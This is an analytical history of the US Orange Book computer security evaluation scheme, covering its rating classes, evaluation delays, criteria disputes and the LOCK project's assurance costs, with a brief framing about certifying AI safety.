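# Why Orange Book high-assurance evaluation declined, and what the causes mean for certified and verified AI safety

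## The Orange Book and the decline to be explained

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, was a United States government standard for rating the security of computer systems. It first appeared on 15 August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a department-wide standard on 26 December 1985. The National Computer Security Center (NCSC), part of the National Security Agency (NSA), examined commercial products against the standard and published its ratings for government buyers in an Evaluated Products List. Ratings ran from D up to A1, which required the vendor to specify the design formally and check it against a mathematical model of the security policy. The term high assurance covers classes B2, B3 and A1, which demanded strong evidence that the security mechanisms worked.

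Officials expected vendors to start at the lower classes and move up. Few products reached the higher classes, and new projects aimed at them had largely stopped by the early 1990s. The government withdrew the Orange Book on 1 January 2000, along with the rest of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's colour-coded manuals, the *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985). People who now propose to certify artificial intelligence systems, or to prove them safe, also rely on developers to produce expensive evidence for an outside evaluator, so it matters why the earlier scheme declined.

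### One computer, several clearances

In the batch-processing era, a defence agency could protect classified work by locking the computer in a vault. That was no longer enough with time-sharing, because many people used one machine at once, possibly from terminals in other buildings, and only the operating system kept them out of each other's files.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes two Air Force requirements that Lipner had studied at the time. The Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but it sometimes had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted to keep classified and unclassified records on one mainframe while people with no clearance continued to use it. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon had a milder requirement: programmers cleared for Secret would write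 models there, and analysts would run them on Top Secret data. Both requirements called for multilevel security, which means holding data of several classification levels on one system whose users have different clearances.

A Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware studied the problem between 1967 and 1969, and its classified report began to circulate in 1970. The task force concluded that the technology of the day could not provide a secure open system, meaning one that protects classified information even though some of its users are uncleared. It also did not expect ordinary commercial software to contain the necessary controls. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had meanwhile funded ADEPT-50, a prototype time-sharing system with labels for classified data, but a 1969 Air Force review found its risks and limitations too great.

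The Air Force still had its requirement, and Roger Schell, a major with a new doctorate from MIT, sponsored research into it. A panel under James Anderson and Ted Glaser met six times between February and September 1972. The panel estimated that doing without multilevel systems cost $100 million a year, and it proposed building them around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to information against the security policy, protects itself from tampering, and is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely. Schell's design for such a mechanism was the security kernel, a small core of hardware and software beneath the rest of the operating system. The approach depends largely on the core being small, because nobody can check all the code in a large operating system. If every access has to pass through the core, a mistake elsewhere cannot release a Secret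 file, so analysts need to check only the core.

A kernel needs a precise policy to enforce. In 1973 Bell and LaPadula, at the research contractor MITRE, published a mathematical model of one. Each subject (a user, or a program running on the user's behalf) has a level L(s), each object (such as a file) has a level L(o), and the levels are ordered from Unclassified up to Top Secret. Two rules govern access:

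- *No reading up*: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- *No writing down*: s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

Suppose an airlift computer holds a flight schedule, which is Unclassified, and a mission order, which is Secret. A clerk without clearance may read the schedule but not the order. An officer working at Secret may read both but write only to the order. She may not write to the schedule because the Air Force trusts her but not every program she runs. A text editor with a hidden function would have all of her access and could copy the order into the schedule, where the clerk could read it. The rule blocks that copy whatever the editor contains. The clerk may add to the order without being able to read it, since this discloses nothing to anyone without clearance. In practice, labels also carried categories for separate subjects. A Boeing network server, for instance, distinguished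 8 levels and 256 categories. With categories, one label is "≥" another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

Such rules are called mandatory access control because users cannot override them. Under discretionary access control, which most commercial systems offered, users decide who to share a file with.

### From building systems to rating them

Anderson's panel assumed that the government would finish the research, write a specification and ask suppliers to build to it. Lipner finds the panel's report "surprisingly silent" about a computer industry that sold to a broad market and treated government wishes as one consideration among several. The largest attempt to follow the plan was Project Guardian, which was to rebuild Honeywell's Multics time-sharing system around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would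 solve any problem worth solving, headquarters never fully funded the project, and it had ended by 1976. ARPA then supported several smaller efforts, including KVM for IBM machines, KSOS for Unix, and SCOMP, a secure minicomputer from Honeywell. Government contractors did the work, and nobody had yet worked out how to get the results into commercial products.

In the late 1970s Steve Walker, who had managed ARPA's security research and moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, vendors would build products to meet them, and government evaluators would rate the results. Lipner could not establish where the idea came from. Vendors disliked it less than the prospect of building to government specifications, but it moved the commercial risk to them. Unlike a contractor, who is paid for a secure system whether or not anyone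 else wants one, a vendor seeking a rating has to expect enough sales to justify the effort.

The Defense Department set up the evaluation center at NSA in 1981, with Schell as deputy director. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had drafted criteria in 1979 that required extensive mandatory controls at every rated level except the lowest. Few existing products could have met them, so the public draft of May 1982 added two classes without mandatory controls, C1 and C2. The Orange Book kept this draft's scale, with one exception. The table's requirements follow the definitions in NSA's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992), and its examples are those Lipner found in the May 1982 draft and in an address Schell gave that month.

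| Class | Official name | Main requirement added | Example in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | None; the product fell short of every higher class | Unevaluated products |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Separation of users and data | Unix and most mature commercial systems |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Individual accountability through logins and audit records | RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret, add-ons for IBM's MVS |
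| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Labels, mandatory access control, an informal policy model | Honeywell's GCOS 3, modified for military command centres |
| B2 | Structured Protection | A formal policy model, mandatory control over all subjects and objects, covert-channel analysis | Multics as modified for the Pentagon |
| B3 | Security Domains | A full reference monitor, without inessential code | Multics as Project Guardian would have left it |
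| A1 | Verified Design | A formal design specification and proof | KVM, KSOS, SCOMP |

A covert channel, in the B2 row, lets a program leak information through side effects, such as how busy it keeps a disk, without writing to any file. The draft also had a class above A1, called A2, which would have required proof down to the source code, but the final text kept only a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1. A1 required a design proof, which shows that a specification satisfies the security model, but not a code proof, which shows that the program satisfies the specification. When Padilla and Benzel (1985) reported SCOMP's A1 rating in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, they noted that the evaluators had made sure the flaws found in testing were corrected but did not guarantee that no others remained.

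The classes mix two kinds of requirement. Security features are what a system can do, such as keep audit records or enforce labels, and assurance is the evidence that it does so correctly. A National Research Council report illustrates the difference with two painted picnic tables that look the same and seat the same number, one made of treated lumber and the other of untreated. NSA defined A1 as equivalent to B3 in function and different only in the analysis behind it, but in the lower classes features and assurance increased together. Smith stresses in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* (2000) that a product had to contain every feature of its class, whatever its purpose, to earn the rating. A bank that wanted strong assurance for a simple product could not get it without military labels. The failure of high-assurance products to sell therefore does not by itself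 show whether customers objected to the price of the assurance or had no use for the features.

The Center's staff did not expect to face that question. They called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They thought vendors would have their existing products rated at C2, add labels to reach B1, and meanwhile start the serious work on B2 and above, where the staff presumed there was demand. Smith reports a belief, or at least a hope, that IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation would take their standard operating systems to the top of the rating scale.

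### Fifteen high-class ratings in fifteen years

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998. In the table below, B2, B3 and A1 share a column. His row totals, yearly totals and counts for 1990 together determine which year each count belongs to.

| Year | C1 | C2 | B1 | B2, B3 and A1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1985 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1986 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
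| 1987 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1988 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1989 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1992 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 1995 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 1996 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1997 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1998 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All years | 1 | 32 | 28 | 15 | 76 |

Six of the fifteen high-class entries were B2, five were B3 and four were A1. A new version of a rated product counts as another entry if it was evaluated again, so there may be fewer products than entries. Smith found that repeats made up an average of 38 per cent of each year's evaluations from 1987 on, although his figure also includes British, Australian and other foreign schemes. The yearly numbers may also be off by about one entry, since on 5 December 1991 NSA listed five high-class ratings as complete,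 one more than Lipner's figures allow by the end of that year.

Sources also disagree about when SCOMP received its A1, the first high-class rating. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) described the system as still under evaluation. *Unix (In)Security* (Glass, 1985), a message sent to a Unix discussion group on 19 January 1985, said that the Center had certified it. The final evaluation report, *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985), is dated 23 September 1985. Lipner's total for 1984 is correct only if SCOMP was rated that year. Most likely, the Center awarded the rating in late 1984 and published its reasons some months later.

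"Decline" describes these figures only loosely. High-assurance ratings were never common, and eleven of the fifteen came after 1991, most of them in 1994 and 1995. But Lipner reports that no vendor started a new system aimed at B2 or above after the Center turned its attention to C2 around the end of the 1980s. The later ratings went to successors of SCOMP, further versions of Trusted Xenix (a Unix-like system for personal computers), and products already under evaluation. NSA's list of December 1991 has two network products in the design-analysis phase as candidates for division A, and the last two A1 entries in Lipner's table date from the middle of the decade. The question is therefore why vendors did not move up to higher ratings as officials had predicted, and why they then stopped trying.

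That description covers three different failures, which writers on the subject often treat as one. Few products entered evaluation for the high classes, few of those under development were finished, and few of the finished ones sold.

On entry, the NSA list is the best evidence. It has 17 products in the two later phases of evaluation, of which only five had B2 or above as a stated target. The five came from Honeywell's federal subsidiary, AT&T's Unix laboratory, Boeing, Gemini Computers and Trusted Information Systems, Walker's own company. IBM, Digital, Hewlett-Packard and Sun all had products in the design-analysis phase, none with a stated target that high. The vendors on whom the plan depended had mostly not come. (Several of their products carried only the label "B", so one or two may have aimed higher than B1.)

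An unfinished evaluation is harder to interpret. Digital cancelled a high-assurance system in 1990. Lipner attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market and describes the system's evaluation as the last of its kind by a major vendor. A vendor can abandon an evaluation because it has concluded that the product will not sell, so a count of abandoned evaluations is weak evidence of how fast the evaluators worked.

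Smith writes that almost every system with a high-assurance rating became a special-purpose product for the military or the intelligence agencies, and that the few exceptions, such as Multics, failed commercially. Multics failed despite completing its evaluation and receiving a B2 rating in 1985. Lipner could find only one high-assurance system still on the market in 2014, a descendant of SCOMP.

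### Five explanations

Participants and historians have offered five causes of the decline. All five could be true, but each depends on facts that could have been different, so evidence could count against any of them.

**Slow evaluation.** On this account, the Center took so long that products were out of date by the time they were rated, so vendors stopped seeking ratings. NSA conceded that the rated version was "almost never" the current one. The account depends on delay having driven vendors away from the high classes in particular. It would be weaker if products rated promptly sold no better than those rated late, or if vendors tolerated similar delays in the lower classes. There is some evidence that they did, because evaluations at C2 and B1 became more frequent in the mid-1990s under the same Center. The comparison is rough, though, because a high-class evaluation involved far more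 work.

**High cost and few buyers** Lipner concludes that few products earned high ratings largely because demand was limited, from government as well as from other buyers. If he is right, a high rating must have added more to a product's cost than customers would pay for it. Evaluation was expensive even for middle ratings. One vendor told Smith informally that a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s had cost $2.5 million. A highly rated product that recovered its costs on the open market would be evidence against this explanation, as would a vendor that gave up despite having firm orders.

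**Personal computers and networks.** The Orange Book was shaped by a time when many users shared a central machine. If customers moved to desktop computers and networks while vendors were still building secure mainframes, the products arrived after the need for them had gone. Vendors who quit before their customers moved must have had another reason. The explanation would also be weaker if high-class products made for desktops and networks fared as badly as the mainframes. Such products did exist. Of the five high-class ratings on NSA's list in December 1991, two belonged to local-network products and one to Trusted Xenix.

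One possible cause of the decline is that the Orange Book's threat model, its assumptions about who may attack, how, and what needs protection, did not fit many customers. Chokhani (1992) describes the Orange Book's focus as protecting information from disclosure and system resources from modification. A company that worries more about falsified accounts than leaked ones gets little from a rule against writing data to a lower classification level. Lipner holds that by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls, but he also cites informal reports that the controls were useful at the Pentagon's data center. The misfit may therefore have been real for businesses and much smaller for parts of the military. Evidence that sites ran multilevel systems for years under the mandatory rules, with few exceptions, would count against this explanation. The 28 entries at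 B1 show that vendors could add labels to ordinary products when the evidence required was modest, but they don't show whether anyone turned the labels on.

**Policy neglect.** Some argue that the government wanted high-assurance products but did not require its own agencies to buy them. This explanation assumes that officials had enough buying power to create a market and chose not to use it. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and C2 evaluations later increased. That is some evidence that vendors respond to requirements, but commercial vendors could easily provide C2's features, and a rule demanding B3 might have produced waivers instead of products. An enforced requirement for B2 or above that vendors still ignored would be strong evidence against this explanation. Lipner thinks the government was too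 small a customer to change how vendors built their systems. If he is right, stricter rules would have left agencies with fewer products to choose from without giving vendors more reason to build high-assurance ones.

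## How long evaluations took and why

There is good evidence that evaluations were slow, but little that delay drove vendors out of the high classes in particular. One reason is that the government's published estimate of how long an evaluation took has no figure for any class above B1.

### From proposal to listing

The estimate comes from the NSA office that carried out evaluations for the NCSC. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998) is a set of questions and answers that the office posted monthly to internet discussion groups. The text is older than the posting, since the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's 1996 posting of the same version gives 13 August 1996 as the date of its last update. By then a vendor went through these steps:

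1. The vendor sent a proposal describing the product and its likely buyers. The law barred the Program from directly evaluating products not intended to protect classified information, so the vendor had to show a market among defence and intelligence agencies. Reviewers also made a first judgement of whether the design could meet the requirements.
2. Evaluators carried out a technical assessment to see whether the design and the supporting documents were complete. If the product looked suitable but unready, the Program's own evaluators or outside contractors could advise the vendor.
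3. About five evaluators spent seven to ten days on an Intensive Preliminary Technical Review, usually at the vendor's site. They read documents and test plans and reported whether the product was ready. If it was, it entered evaluation once the Program had staff free.
4. The vendor trained the evaluation team in the product's internal workings. The team analysed the hardware, software and documents, and ran the vendor's tests as well as tests of its own.
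5. Senior evaluators reviewed the results. If they were satisfied, the product went onto the Evaluated Products List, though the detailed report sometimes followed much later.

The Trusted Product Evaluation Program expected a C2 or B1 product to take about a year to go from a successful preliminary review to the final technical review. It recommended holding the preliminary review about eight months before the product went on sale, so a vendor who kept to that schedule would have sold the product unrated for about four months. The Program warned that evaluation took longer for B2, B3 and A1 products and advised starting even earlier. Its evaluators usually joined those projects earlier in the design, which made up some of the difference.

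The one-year figure leaves out the time vendors spent preparing for the preliminary review, which could vary widely. In earlier years the NCSC announced products as "in evaluation" before their documents and tests were in order, and vendors fixed these during the evaluation. The Program acknowledged that those evaluations took longer. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from measuring from a later point, and a vendor's total wait may have shrunk by less than the reported evaluation times did.

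*Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security*, a chapter of a 1991 National Research Council committee report that drew on a briefing by NCSC officials, describes the older procedure. After a preliminary review of the proposal, the NCSC monitored the vendor's work and commented on it during a vendor assistance phase, which usually ended six to eight months before the product's release. Evaluators then studied the design and implementation in depth and wrote an initial report, and the vendor usually released the product for trial use. The last step before listing was a formal evaluation, with performance tests and attempts to break in.

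The committee called the NCSC's examination of finished products "very time consuming" and complained that it slowed the delivery of evaluated systems to the market. It recommended an independent review of the design, followed by evaluation of systems already in use. But vendors usually began shipping to ordinary customers during the formal evaluation, so the delay mattered most to buyers who needed the rating before using the product. Companies selling standard operating systems could earn money from other customers in the meantime, unlike companies whose only likely customers were defence agencies.

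### Deciding what the requirements meant

Much of the time went into working out what the Orange Book required. Its authors had worked together for years, shared a vocabulary, and thought their wording was precise. One of them was Schaefer, who became the Center's chief scientist in April 1982. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he recalls that when evaluators asked for explanations, the authors often disagreed about what a term meant.

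After August 1983, the Center's management refused to correct the text. It wanted the military services and agencies to accept the Orange Book as a department-wide standard, and new wording could have reopened the argument. Schaefer and his colleagues spent the next two years defending criteria they knew were flawed.

Interpreting the criteria could also be slow. Two senior members of the Center, Dan Edwards and Mario Tinto, decided that evaluators should record their technical decisions to serve as something like case law. A criteria interpretation was an official ruling on how a requirement applied to a particular design. Evaluators drafted a proposal, others commented on it, the evaluators revised it, and it was reviewed again before publication. Schaefer says the process took "weeks to months to years".

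The disputes over "named objects" show why a vendor could not just keep working while it waited for a ruling. At C2 a system had to control access to named objects, such as files and programs. Lipner found evaluators and vendors arguing over whether the term also covered interprocess communication channels, which running programs use to pass data to one another. Suppose a vendor's operating system controlled access to files but not to these channels. If the channels counted, the vendor had to add access checks and audit records for them, then test and document the new code; otherwise, the system could pass as it was. The vendor needed to know before settling the design, because changing it later would be expensive. But until the ruling came, any advice from the evaluation team might be overturned.

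Other questions had less to do with any practical danger. The C2 requirements allowed the trusted computing base, the part of a system that enforces its security policy, to control only "a defined subset" of users' programs and files, so evaluators had to ask what rules applied when a program outside the subset tried to use a file inside it, and whether the system had to record the attempt. Schaefer thought such questions absurd, but the Center put off decisions for months until its staff nearly all agreed.

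In 1985 the Center's evaluation staff set up a "Criteria Discussion" forum on the NCSC's Multics computer, where evaluators and vendors could openly debate requirements at every class. By 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries. Entry 794, from March 1988, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner uses it to illustrate how evaluators saw their role. He also notices an adversarial tone in some exchanges from the mid and late 1980s, though most entries were technical. If the entries were numbered in order, more than two thirds came after entry 794, so evaluators and vendors still had questions to debate after several years of rulings. The number of entries is a poor measure of delay, however, because more entries may mean only that more products were under evaluation, and a discussion could save a vendor from a mistake.

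Documentation caused a different kind of dispute. The Orange Book's requirements were fairly clear, but evaluators asked for more. At C2 it required a description of the system's "philosophy of protection" and of the interfaces between modules, and B1 added an informal model of the security policy. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much fuller design documents at both classes, arguing that they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Their argument has some support from a National Research Council committee, which observed that evaluators could not examine every part of a complex system as deeply as they would like, and so had to rely on indirect evidence such as documents and development practices. Vendors thought the demand excessive for moderate ratings. Many had patchy or outdated design documents, and they hired staff or contractors to write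 new ones for the evaluators that their own developers did not use.

Evaluators and vendors at the time called this kind of growth "criteria creep". Schaefer writes that interpretations were supposed only to clarify requirements but always seemed to add to them, and that the additions applied to evaluations already under way. Incentives may explain why the interpretations kept adding requirements. Evaluators would share the blame if a product they had passed had a serious flaw, while the vendor paid for any extra work they demanded.

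A former vendor employee told Lipner that evaluators "made up" an interpretation when an unusual product did not fit their idea of how a system should work. His company's distributed system controlled access by an unfamiliar method, and the evaluators required a tool that would report users' access rights in a form they could understand. The company could not have learned of this requirement from the Orange Book. This is only the vendor's side of the dispute, though, and it is reasonable to require that administrators be able to see who has access to what.

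### RACF and KVM

RACF, IBM's security add-on, is a poor example of these disputes, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside them. The 1982 draft listed it as an example of C2, but when the evaluation finished in 1984, the Center gave it a C1, the only one it ever awarded.

Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM, says that RACF fell short on auditing because IBM knew that some customers wanted to turn off audit records to make their systems run faster. Lipner could find no document that gives the reason, but he recalls that discussions at the time centred on object reuse, the requirement that a new file contain no data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much. ACF2, a competing product, included it and earned a C2 at about the same time.

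Both accounts may be right, since C2 required both auditing and protection against object reuse. In each, IBM put its customers' performance ahead of the higher rating. Lipner adds that the object-reuse problem should have been evident to anyone who read the Orange Book. RACF is therefore evidence that a large vendor would decline to meet a requirement that hurt performance, even at C2, but it provides little evidence about slow or unpredictable interpretation.

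KVM shows more clearly how a dispute over wording could endanger a high-assurance product. It divided an IBM mainframe into virtual machines, each of which behaved like a separate computer and could have several users. Its security kernel kept the virtual machines apart but could not detect how users inside one of them shared files. The lower classes required control over individual users and a record of what each had done, and every higher class inherited those requirements. Schaefer reports that the evaluators wanted to insist on a single user for each virtual machine. Without that restriction, he says, KVM would have received a D, although it satisfied the architectural and formal verification requirements for A1. He regrets that the Orange Book did not identify its most important requirements. If it had, he thinks, the Center might have rated more A1 products.

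### The evaluators

Few people in the United States had long experience of computer security in the early 1980s, and many of those who did preferred building systems to evaluating them. The NCSC and the research organisations that supplied it with evaluators therefore hired young computer science graduates and trained them intensively. Vendors complained that these evaluators knew less than the developers whose work they judged, and Schaefer remembers vendors calling them "wet behind the ears".

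The senior staff had intended evaluation teams to show vendors how to solve or work around design problems, but the teams seldom did. Government lawyers saw a difference between advising a company and directing it as though it were a contractor, and the National Research Council was told that the NCSC deliberately avoided "advising" vendors. Vendors who could have used early guidance often learned of a problem only when evaluators objected to the finished design. By 1996 the Program had made advice a regular step in the procedure, which suggests that it had come to see the earlier restraint as a mistake, or at least as avoidable.

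Inexperience probably slowed evaluations more in the high classes than in the lower ones. The committee pointed out that evaluators could work faster after seeing many products at the same rating. Evaluators had plenty of practice at C2, but an A1 evaluation might be the first that anyone on the team had attempted. The commercial vendors the Center had hoped to attract were also less used to government documentation than defence contractors were.

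Schaefer says he pressed NCSC management to break a stalemate in at least two evaluations, one at A1 and one at B2. In each case, the evaluators had too little guidance to know when they had checked enough. Meanwhile, the vendor had to start earning money from the product or disband the team that had built it. Senior staff who intervened risked making matters worse, because the evaluators knew the details and resented having their authority undercut.

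### Rated versions and versions on sale

A rating applied to one version of the software on specified hardware. While the evaluators examined that version, the vendor kept fixing faults and adding features. If a vendor issued a maintenance release every six months, a one-year evaluation would leave the rated version two releases behind. An agency that needed a rating then had to choose between an old version with known faults and a current version whose rating had lapsed. Schaefer also recalls evaluations that took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor gave up.

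Evaluating every release from scratch would have kept the gap open permanently. The NCSC therefore introduced the Ratings Maintenance Program (RAMP), which let a vendor carry a rating forward to new versions. An analyst at the company examined each change as the developers made it and worked with a contact at the evaluation office. The vendor then presented the changes and the analysis to a Technical Review Board, which recommended whether the new version should keep the rating. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program expected this to take far less time than a full evaluation. RAMP saved time by moving the burden of proof to the vendor, whose own staff did the security analysis.

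During Schaefer's time at the Center, the staff could not agree on how to apply RAMP at B2 or above, and in 1991 the NCSC still intended it only for the lower classes, C2 and B1. They probably hesitated because a change that looks harmless can open a covert channel, and because at A1 the formal specification has to remain accurate when the software changes. Customers for the high classes were also paying for outside scrutiny, which an analysis by the vendor's own employees could not fully replace.

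A vendor at B2 or above therefore faced the full delay again with each version it wanted rated. This is the clearest reason in the records to expect delay to do more damage at the top of the scale. SCOMP's successors and Trusted Xenix still obtained repeated ratings.

### Whether delay was worse in the high classes

The growth in C2 and B1 ratings weakens the case that delays caused the decline. The arguments over named objects and design documents mostly concerned those two classes, yet vendors kept submitting products for them. According to the National Academies, there was a trend towards B1 systems by 1990, and many of these were adapted from products with fewer security features. Those vendors had started before the later reforms could have helped them.

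But the "C2 by '92" policy gave C2 vendors a reason to tolerate delay, and by the mid-1990s vendors and evaluators had had ten years to learn the process. A1 vendors had neither advantage, so delay could still have harmed them despite the growth at C2. That growth does show that if delay drove vendors away from the high classes, it must have been much worse or much more expensive there.

It is hard to establish how much longer high-assurance evaluations took. Blacker, a high-assurance system for military networks, spent five years in evaluation, while the Program later expected evaluations at the lower levels C2 and B1 to take one year. But Blacker is only one case, and the one-year estimate didn't include the time a vendor spent preparing its documents and passing a preliminary review.

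Lists of finished evaluations are a poor guide to how long evaluations took, because they leave out products that vendors abandoned, such as Digital's VAX security kernel. If the slowest evaluations were the most likely to be abandoned, the finished ones would make the process look faster than it was. Dates for abandoned evaluations would also be hard to interpret, because a company that has lost interest in a product answers evaluators' questions slowly.

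Even in a finished evaluation, elapsed time includes the vendor's delays as well as the evaluators'. Some products arrived with incomplete documents, and some vendors changed the configuration they planned to sell. The Multics and SCOMP evaluations lost a great deal of time to imprecise requirements, by Schaefer's account. They also found technical problems that the vendors then corrected, so some of the time went into improving the security that the rating was supposed to certify.

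Schaefer blames the slow, overcautious process for ending vendors' participation, mainly because it made cost and time uncertain. Uncertainty is a more persuasive explanation than length alone, because a company can budget for an evaluation it knows will take three years, but not easily for one in which a ruling may arrive next month or in two years and may require a new design. B1 vendors could often bear that risk because they were modifying systems that already had customers. At B2 and above, vendors had to design security in from the start, and they were spending the money before they knew whether anyone would buy the result.

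## What high-assurance projects cost and sold

Few developers of high-assurance systems published their costs. The main exception is the Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK), whose government contract required the developers to account for every hour of work. Smith (2001) sorted those records by activity in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, so the cost of formal assurance can be separated from the cost of building the system.

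### The LOCK labour records

The NCSC started LOCK to see whether developers could meet or exceed the A1 requirements in a general-purpose system. Honeywell won the contract in 1987, and in 1989 it spun off the team as Secure Computing Corporation, where Smith later worked. Development up to 1992 cost about $23 million. LOCK was a time-sharing machine in which a separate processor made the access decisions and built-in encryption protected the disks. Smith counted 115,887 program statements in its trusted computing base, excluding comments and blank lines. The designers kept LOCK/ix, the Unix layer that users saw, outside the trusted base so that it would not need formal analysis.

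Formal assurance consisted of three tasks. The team wrote the security policy and the design of the trusted base's interface in Gypsy, a specification language with its own proof-checking software. Mathematicians then proved that the design was consistent with the policy. Finally, staff compared the design with the program, item by item, to see whether they matched. The team did not attempt to prove the program itself.

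| Activity | Labour hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 | 14% |
| Security-critical software (design, coding, unit tests) | 64,448 | 30% |
| Formal specifications and lemmas | 21,635 | 10% |
| Matching specifications to code | 9,217 | 4% |
| Proofs and covert-channel analysis | 6,729 | 3% |
| LOCK/ix | 18,250 | 9% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 9% |
| Cryptographic assurance | 6,582 | 3% |
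| Integration and testing | 36,192 | 17% |
| Total | 211,391 | 100% |

The three formal tasks took 37,581 hours and added 58 per cent to the cost of the security-critical software, which was only one part of the project. Formal assurance took 18 per cent of all the software labour. Together with the encryption checks that the government required, it raised the software effort by 26 per cent.

Smith thinks the 58 per cent somewhat overstates the relative cost, because some of the system engineering and testing also belonged to the trusted base, and including that work would increase the figure it is compared with. But it understates the full cost of an A1 rating, because the team matched the specifications to the code only for the data structures and two of the trusted base's services, and never went through an A1 evaluation.

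The records also omit some indirect costs of the formal work. Managers could not hire enough mathematicians to finish that work before coding began, and they knew a long delay might get the project cancelled, so they ran it alongside the coding. The proofs were still under way when system testing started, and the design flaws they exposed at that stage required larger changes than the faults testers found. Programmers presumably recorded the time spent on those changes as ordinary software work.

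Smith gives cost and schedule as the reasons for stopping short of an evaluation. The government had reviewed the documents during development, but a new team of evaluators could still have demanded expensive revisions, and Secure Computing was too small a company to take that risk. Smith (2013) adds in *TCSEC*, the notes for a conference talk, that the developers had expected NSA to pay for the evaluation but that the agency was not "institutionally prepared" to do so. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware, and NSA did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version.

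The company still found military customers. It gave them the specifications, proofs and analyses directly, and they used these instead of a rating to decide whether to approve the system for classified data.

### What the formal work found

Smith also recorded which activities had uncovered the flaws in LOCK's multilevel security. The hours in this table cover only the activities listed.

| Activity | Share of flaws found | Share of hours |
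|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal design specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The formal tasks found 68 per cent of these flaws in 47 per cent of the hours. Nobody can prove anything about a design without first writing the specifications, so the apparent efficiency of proof has to be judged with that work included. Together, the formal specifications and the proofs found half the flaws in just over a third of the hours.

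LOCK makes testing look worse than it should, because it was a research project that put formal work ahead of testing. Its staff never systematically tested every possible access among a set of security levels. When developers ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found many flaws in the multilevel security mechanisms.

That successor was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed electronic mail between classified and unclassified networks. The company began work on it in 1993 and installed the first one in 1994, after spending about $9 million on improvements. During a 90-day study, developers, testers and the formal assurance team found roughly 205 flaws of all kinds. The assurance team found 39 of them, or 19 per cent, although its effort was between a third and a half of the testers'. Only 24 flaws, or 12 per cent, concerned multilevel security, the property the team was looking for. (Smith's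 abstract gives this share as 14 per cent.)

LOCK's other flaws also mattered to buyers. It had proved too unreliable for serious use, and about half the work of turning it into the Guard went into reliability and performance. Speed was a smaller problem. The government had asked for at least 80 per cent of the performance of a comparable Unix machine, and LOCK eventually reached about 97 per cent on a commercial benchmark. Formal assurance could raise a system's cost without making the system slow, but it did little to prevent crashes.

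### How far the records can be trusted

The records are an unusually good account of hours worked. The project divided its work into more than 318 tasks, and government auditors checked how staff reported their time. Smith then grouped the tasks into larger categories and had senior members of the project review his choices. He rechecked the data several times before publishing it.

The records are a much weaker guide to what assurance cost other companies. Nobody built a second LOCK without the assurance work, so the 58 per cent figure comes from subtracting the hours labelled as assurance and assuming that all the other work would have taken the same number of hours. LOCK also had a custom processor and military encryption that most vendors would have left out. A contractor advancing the state of the art for one government customer may spend its hours quite differently from a company trying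 to reach the market first.

Schell, the former deputy director of the evaluation center, told Smith that the figures were completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, notably Blacker, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. According to Smith, Schell had no documents to support the comparison, and published, peer-reviewed accounts of LOCK contradict his conclusion. Smith is right to prefer the documented case, but that doesn't show LOCK was typical. Without comparable records from Blacker or another A1 project, there is no way to tell whether 58 per cent was high or low.

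### Two to six lines a day

LOCK's 58 per cent covered a proof of the design but not of the program. Proving the program would have cost far more, at least with early 1980s tools. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) cites an estimate based on the Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of just over 4,000 lines verified with Gypsy. Highly trained specialists produced perhaps two to six verified lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

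As a rough comparison, LOCK's staff spent 102,029 hours writing the trusted base and doing the formal work on it, or about nine lines per eight-hour day. Proving the same amount of code at two to six lines a day would have taken between 155,000 and 464,000 hours. All 200 specialists, working on nothing else, would have needed 97 to 290 working days to finish this one product. The two projects may have counted lines differently, and the estimate could well be too low for LOCK, because proofs about large programs may need more work per line than proofs about small ones. Even so, the estimate helps explain why the Orange Book left code proof out of A1.

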